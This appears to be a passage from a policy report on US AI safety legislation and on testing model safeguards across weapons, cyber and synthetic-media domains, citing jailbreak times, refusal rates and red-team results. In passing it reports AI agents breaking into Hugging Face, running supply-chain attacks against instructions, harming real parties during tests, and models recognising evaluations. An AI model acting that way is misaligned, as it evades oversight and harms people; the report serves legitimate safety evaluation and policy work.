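The FRONTIER Act comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would cover criminals who direct an AI themselves, whom California's definition leaves out, because it counts help with a cyber weapon whether or not a person supervises the model. It would also require the biggest developers to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers to assess their safeguards continually.

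Commerce could issue a provisional order that lasts 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which Commerce would have to justify the order. The letter that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June had none of these limits.

The blocking power in Anthropic's draft is narrower. It covers biological weapons but not nuclear, radiological or chemical ones, so Commerce could not use it against a model that gave expert help with a nuclear bomb. The omission is odd, because Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the government. The Attorney General might still be able to invoke the Atomic Energy Act, though how far that Act applies to AI models is uncertain.

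Commerce would also need a judge's approval before acting, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making orders like June's harder to issue. Review by a judge is still a sensible protection when the government has days to act, but perhaps not when it has hours.

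Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. They did so two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill would probably not have covered that break-in, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to others and only to incidents outside structured testing. None of these three powers would let anyone recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

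The proposals differ most over state law. A federal ceiling stops states from adding duties, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state rules. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is a ceiling on the three subjects it covers, and its targets include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would be a floor. Obernolte has not yet endorsed the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu would reject a ceiling. Anthropic's draft would override state rules, though the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

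When Congress overrides state laws in one domain, it can cancel a rule in another. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended for three years state laws on how companies build models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office expected the suspension to reach parts of California's law on marking AI-generated content. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because of its sweeping override. The more careful FRONTIER Act preserves state laws that protect minors or regulate how people use AI, so state laws against sexual deepfakes should largely survive it.

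A federal ceiling would spare companies from filing fifty versions of the same report, but it would also stop a state from adding a trigger for catastrophic harm spread over many small incidents. As a compromise, California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The company then reports once, and the state rule stays in place in case the federal one disappears.

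Any of these proposals that Congress does not pass before 3 January will have to start again in the new Congress. Common rules are also slow to pass because Congress divides its work by subject. As a single bill, the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills.

### The objection that common rules become paperwork

Critics of common rules fear that companies will satisfy them with paperwork alone. California's law partly supports this fear. A large developer must describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and several other matters, but it sets the thresholds itself, so it could publish a framework with lax limits and still comply fully. The law does require the developer to follow its framework and forbids materially false statements about it. The regulator can therefore enforce the framework but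 has little power to demand stricter limits.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by setting minimum requirements and having the verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate. Its benchmark is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would find this benchmark very hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened.

A second concern is that common rules will copy whichever domain people have studied most. NIST covers all four domains in its main text but has detailed appendices only for chemical and biological misuse and for cyber misuse. OpenAI likewise defines its upper CBRN tiers only in biological and chemical terms. Inspectors trained in biological misuse might ask an image service to run a trial with novices, which would reveal almost nothing, and never ask how the service checks consent.

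Defenders of common rules can reply that domain annexes would supply the missing detail. NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse is about as long as its account of all seven objectives, which suggests how much the common part has to leave out. The EU's code instead requires expertise without describing the science. Under the code, testers must know the domain, which Samwald and colleagues suggest they could show with, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers they imagine. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers hire specialists for part of an assessment but keep the verifiers responsible for all of it.

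This reply fails if nobody writes the annexes, so a shared law should name an author and a deadline for each one. For example, the NNSA could write the nuclear annex and CAISI the one on cyberattacks. The FTC could write the one on synthetic media, since it already deals with the platforms and knows what victims report.

### A test for sorting duties

Legislators can sort most duties by asking whether a person needs knowledge of the domain to carry out the duty, and whether an inspector needs it to check the work. If neither does, one rule can serve every domain. Otherwise, the shared rule needs an annex or a specialist inspector.

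| Duty | Domain knowledge needed to carry it out? | Domain knowledge needed to check it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect employees who report dangers | No | No | Common rule |
| Guard the model's weights against theft | No, the same security protects every capability | No | Common rule |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | Yes, to recognise an incident | Only to find unreported ones | Common deadline and form, separate definitions |
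| Run a nuclear classifier built from government indicators | Very little | Yes, and a security clearance | Nuclear annex |
| Test whether a model helps novices make a virus | Yes | Yes | Biological annex |

The nuclear classifier shows why both questions matter. A company's engineers can run it without knowing any secrets, so a legislator who asked only the first question would put it under the common rule. A general inspector might then approve it even if it missed the most dangerous answers.

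The common layer can cover part of a duty by requiring proof of qualifications. Any official can check whether a tester has three years of relevant experience, whatever the field. This check takes little effort, but a well-qualified team can still run a poor test, so the annex should also require specialists to read a sample of the results.

The test works only for duties that the same kind of company could owe in every domain. Removing a fake nude within 48 hours takes no special knowledge, and anyone can see whether the picture is gone. The test would therefore make removal a common rule, although removing pictures would do nothing to stop a weapon. Before applying the test, legislators should settle who would owe the duty and whether it would prevent any harm in each domain.

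Any official can apply the 50-death threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but only an expert can judge whether a model gave "expert-level" help with a weapon. To assess the reports it receives, the Office of Emergency Services may need a virologist for one and a nuclear weapons specialist for the next.

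## Testing safeguards across domains

Testing a safeguard means trying to get an answer that the developer meant to block, then judging whether that answer would help someone do harm. One team can make most of the attempts in every domain, but judging the answers usually takes someone who knows the field.

### What one team can test in every domain

Four parts of a company's defences work in much the same way whatever the subject.

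- Access controls: testers apply for vetted access with credentials that should not qualify, and count how many applications the company approves.
- Monitoring: testers behave like persistent misusers and record how long the company takes to notice.
- Resistance to universal jailbreaks: testers look for one method that unlocks many harmful requests and record how long the search takes.
- Response to reports: testers tell the company about a weakness, time the repair and then try the weakness again.

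Universal jailbreaks are the best argument for a shared testing team. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain, so a "universal" jailbreak may unlock most biological requests and hardly any cyber ones. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that jailbreaks built with expert help were far more likely than randomly assembled ones to work in three or more domains.

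If biologists and security researchers tested a model separately, the biologists might report a jailbreak that also works in other domains, and the company might repair only its biological filter. A shared team can retry every reported jailbreak in all the domains, before and after the repair.

### What needs a specialist

A model's answer to a forbidden question may not help anyone, because it may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it. In cybersecurity, testers can automate much of the assessment by running an exploit to see whether it works. OpenAI rates jailbreaks this way, checking whether a model whose safeguards have been bypassed can still write working exploits for a standard set of known flaws.

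Nobody can safely check instructions for making a pathogen by following them. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical safeguards, grades answers by how far a person could act on them. The most common failure was an answer that gave away part of the technical information. Complete procedures were much rarer. A specialist has to judge whether the missing part is easy to find.

Specialists also have to decide which questions a model should refuse, because a general tester could not sort those from the harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, did this for GPT-6 Astra. With its safeguards, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

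*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models.

### What the UK institute found

The most useful public figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it obtained this way were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

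Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, gave further figures that month in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The times in the table are how long AISI's experts took to find a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological requests, on two models released six months apart | 10 minutes, on the earlier model | More than 7 hours, on the later one | 40 |
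| One model, on different kinds of request | 10 minutes, for other harmful requests | 5 hours, for biological ones | 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

Davies calls time a rough measure, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The fortyfold rise also comes from comparing only two models, which is too few to establish a trend. The earlier model had a weakness that was already public, while AISI had to find a new one in the later model. Still, the figures show that a company can make a model much harder to break.

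AISI had not listed a second edition by late October 2026, so newer results concern single models. In the spring, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. A jailbreak for non-biological requests took 10 minutes in 2025, so companies have probably begun to protect cyber more seriously, although the models and requests were different.

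Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. It adds that OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks and that AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks had used more than 700,000 hours of chip time.

FAR.AI, by contrast, found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol that July. It tested the model after OpenAI's repairs and left out attacks that adapt to the model's refusals, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Finding no jailbreak with a standard set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that determined experts would fail to find one.

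For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported in September that four private red-teaming organisations had found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with exploits, and it added defences against them. AISI's published cyber tests of Astra do not show how strong the safeguards are, because AISI ran the tests in both *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with cyber safeguards switched off.

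### Protection follows investment

Using data from a public competition to attack AI models, AISI found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted (R² = 0.097). Some researchers had hoped that more capable models would understand harmful requests well enough to resist jailbreaks without extra safeguards. Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to companies' targeted work, such as separate classifiers for biological requests.

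Safeguards can improve in one domain without improving in others, as they did in Grok. With expert help, FAR.AI found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as before or more, according to the *AI Security Leaderboard*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak for cyber cost about $24.

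GPT-6 Astra is a partial counterexample. Without the production filters, it refused 97.3% of high-risk biological attacks, 91.5% of cyber attacks and 94.7% of moderate violence attacks on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 5.8%, 59.0% and 21.6%, respectively, partly because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models. Still, general training against jailbreaks seems able to protect several domains at once, if a company funds it.

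Uneven results across domains do not always mean that a company has neglected one of them. AISI points out that misuse may be easier to block without hurting legitimate users when few harmless requests resemble it, so biological misuse may be easier to block than cyber misuse. A regulator who sees a result of five hours in one domain and 10 minutes in another should ask the company to explain the gap. Legitimate demand from security teams would be a good explanation for weaker cyber safeguards, but not for failing to block requests that no honest customer makes.

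The comparison was possible only because the same testers had tried both. A team that tested only biology would have reported five hours, and people might have concluded that the model was well defended. A team that tests several domains can still miss one that is not on its list. FAR.AI's five domains do not include fake images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for its image generator, so a reader of the language model's card may never see the image generator's results.

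### Who does shared testing now

AISI covers the widest range of misuse. It lists work on chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, fraud, AI-generated child abuse images and, with the company ElevenLabs, cloned voices, but no nuclear test. It has published methods or findings about particular models for most of these areas. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI has about 100 employees and £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart, CAISI, will receive about $10 million this year. The British sum is not an annual budget, so the yearly difference in funding is smaller than that.

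The two institutes often work together. They tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, which trailed the leading closed American models. OpenAI says they have also red-teamed its biological safeguards. The company takes part voluntarily and describes the work only through examples, so outsiders cannot tell how well the safeguards performed.

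Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from several countries. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. The network has since published points of agreement on how to run evaluations and met again in Seoul in July 2026. Fraud and data leaks are sensible subjects to share because members can take part without revealing weapons secrets. That is not true of nuclear testing, so the network is unlikely to fill the gap there.

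Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside AI companies, with access that customers do not get. OpenAI's four private red teams could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked them, so they could look for weak points much more systematically. They covered biology and cyber, and the public has only OpenAI's summary of their findings. An AISI team tests the monitors that companies run on their own internal systems, and it has published early lessons. Such access makes a test harder to pass, but a company that pays the testers or chooses what they may publish can still hide a bad result. A rule could require evaluators to send their results directly to the regulator.

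Independent groups publish more. FAR.AI released its counts for all four models by name. The security company Gray Swan keeps separate chemical and biological scores for 54 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November, 5.7% of single attempts on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological ones got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 6.2% chance, 15 attempts would have about a 62% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* confirms that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

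The Frontier Model Forum, through which companies share information, has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Each of the four ratings runs from zero to three, and the gain over existing tools limits how high or low the total can go. The scale covers only cyber. A jailbreak gets the top mark for scope if it works for two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, but the score doesn't reflect whether it also gets a model to answer biological questions. A company could therefore give low priority to a jailbreak whose main danger lies in another domain. Adding a fifth rating for risks outside cyber would be a small change.

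### How shared testing fails

An average score can hide a weak domain. On OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts, GPT-6 Sol refused an average of 85% across five categories, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 80%. But Luna refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts and Sol only 79.8%, so a bank concerned mainly with cyberattacks would get weaker protection if it chose Sol for its higher average. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) similarly found that Fable 5.1 was the weakest of three Claude models in seven of ten categories of harm but the strongest on child safety.

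Nuclear test results cannot be pooled publicly with those from other domains. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) has 500 expert-written prompts, some of them on nuclear weapons, but uses only unclassified information. Public tests like this can show whether a model refuses an alarming question, but not whether it would reveal a real secret in answer to a harmless-sounding one. Readers might therefore mistake a good public score for the result of the government's secret test.

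Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI considered this the main limitation of its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research saw signs of this in 41.1% of samples when the model reasoned at length. A model that suspects a test might refuse more often than it would with a real customer, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. Separate classifiers are probably less affected, since they only score text. Testers can reduce the problem by building their questions from real conversations, as OpenAI does for some tests of its monitors.

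Findings about one domain can help attackers in another. If a researcher tests a jailbreak only on requests for insulting jokes and then publishes it, the publication could unintentionally help people seeking information about nerve agents. Testers should therefore try a jailbreak in every domain before publishing it, and base how much they reveal on the most dangerous domain where it works. FAR.AI published its counts and abridged examples but gave the full transcripts only to the companies affected. OpenAI keeps the full report on its safeguards internal for a similar reason.

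Testing can cause harm, as when AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. A body that tests every domain also holds working jailbreaks for many companies' models, so thieves have more reason to target it than a team that tests only one.

### A results table for regulators

A regulator could ask for the results on one page, with a row for each domain. **All the entries in this example are invented.**

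| Domain | Who judged the answers | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests refused | Repairs that held when retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Virologists | 9 hours | 98% | 5% | 3 of 3 |
| Chemical | Chemists | 2 hours | 95% | 3% | 2 of 2 |
| Cyber | Security researchers, with software that runs the exploits | 6 hours | 91% | 8% | 4 of 5 |
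| Nuclear | Government staff with clearances | Secret | Secret, but the agency confirms that the model met its limit | 1% | Secret |
| Synthetic media | Testers using photographs of consenting adults | 10 minutes | 52% | 2% | 0 of 1 |

The four public figures for blocked requests average 84%, even though the service lets through nearly half of the requests to undress somebody. The page should therefore not show an average, because it would obscure that weakness. The column for harmless requests helps readers identify high scores that come from refusing too much, which OpenAI says may explain some of Luna's high scores.

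Results that apply to the whole company would go above the rows: how many unqualified applicants got vetted access, how long the company took to act on a report, and how often the model showed signs of recognising a test. The page should also give the exact version tested, whether the safeguards were on and who paid the testers.

A test report should give the number of requests behind each percentage, since a safeguard that blocks 49 of 50 biological requests (98%) could still let through about 9% of a larger number.

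The same page would mean little for an open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The developer should instead report results after fine-tuning, even if it filtered the training data, because AISI found in October that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models but that further training might undo its effect.

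"Not tested" should be a permitted entry, with a reason beside it, but leaving out a row should not.
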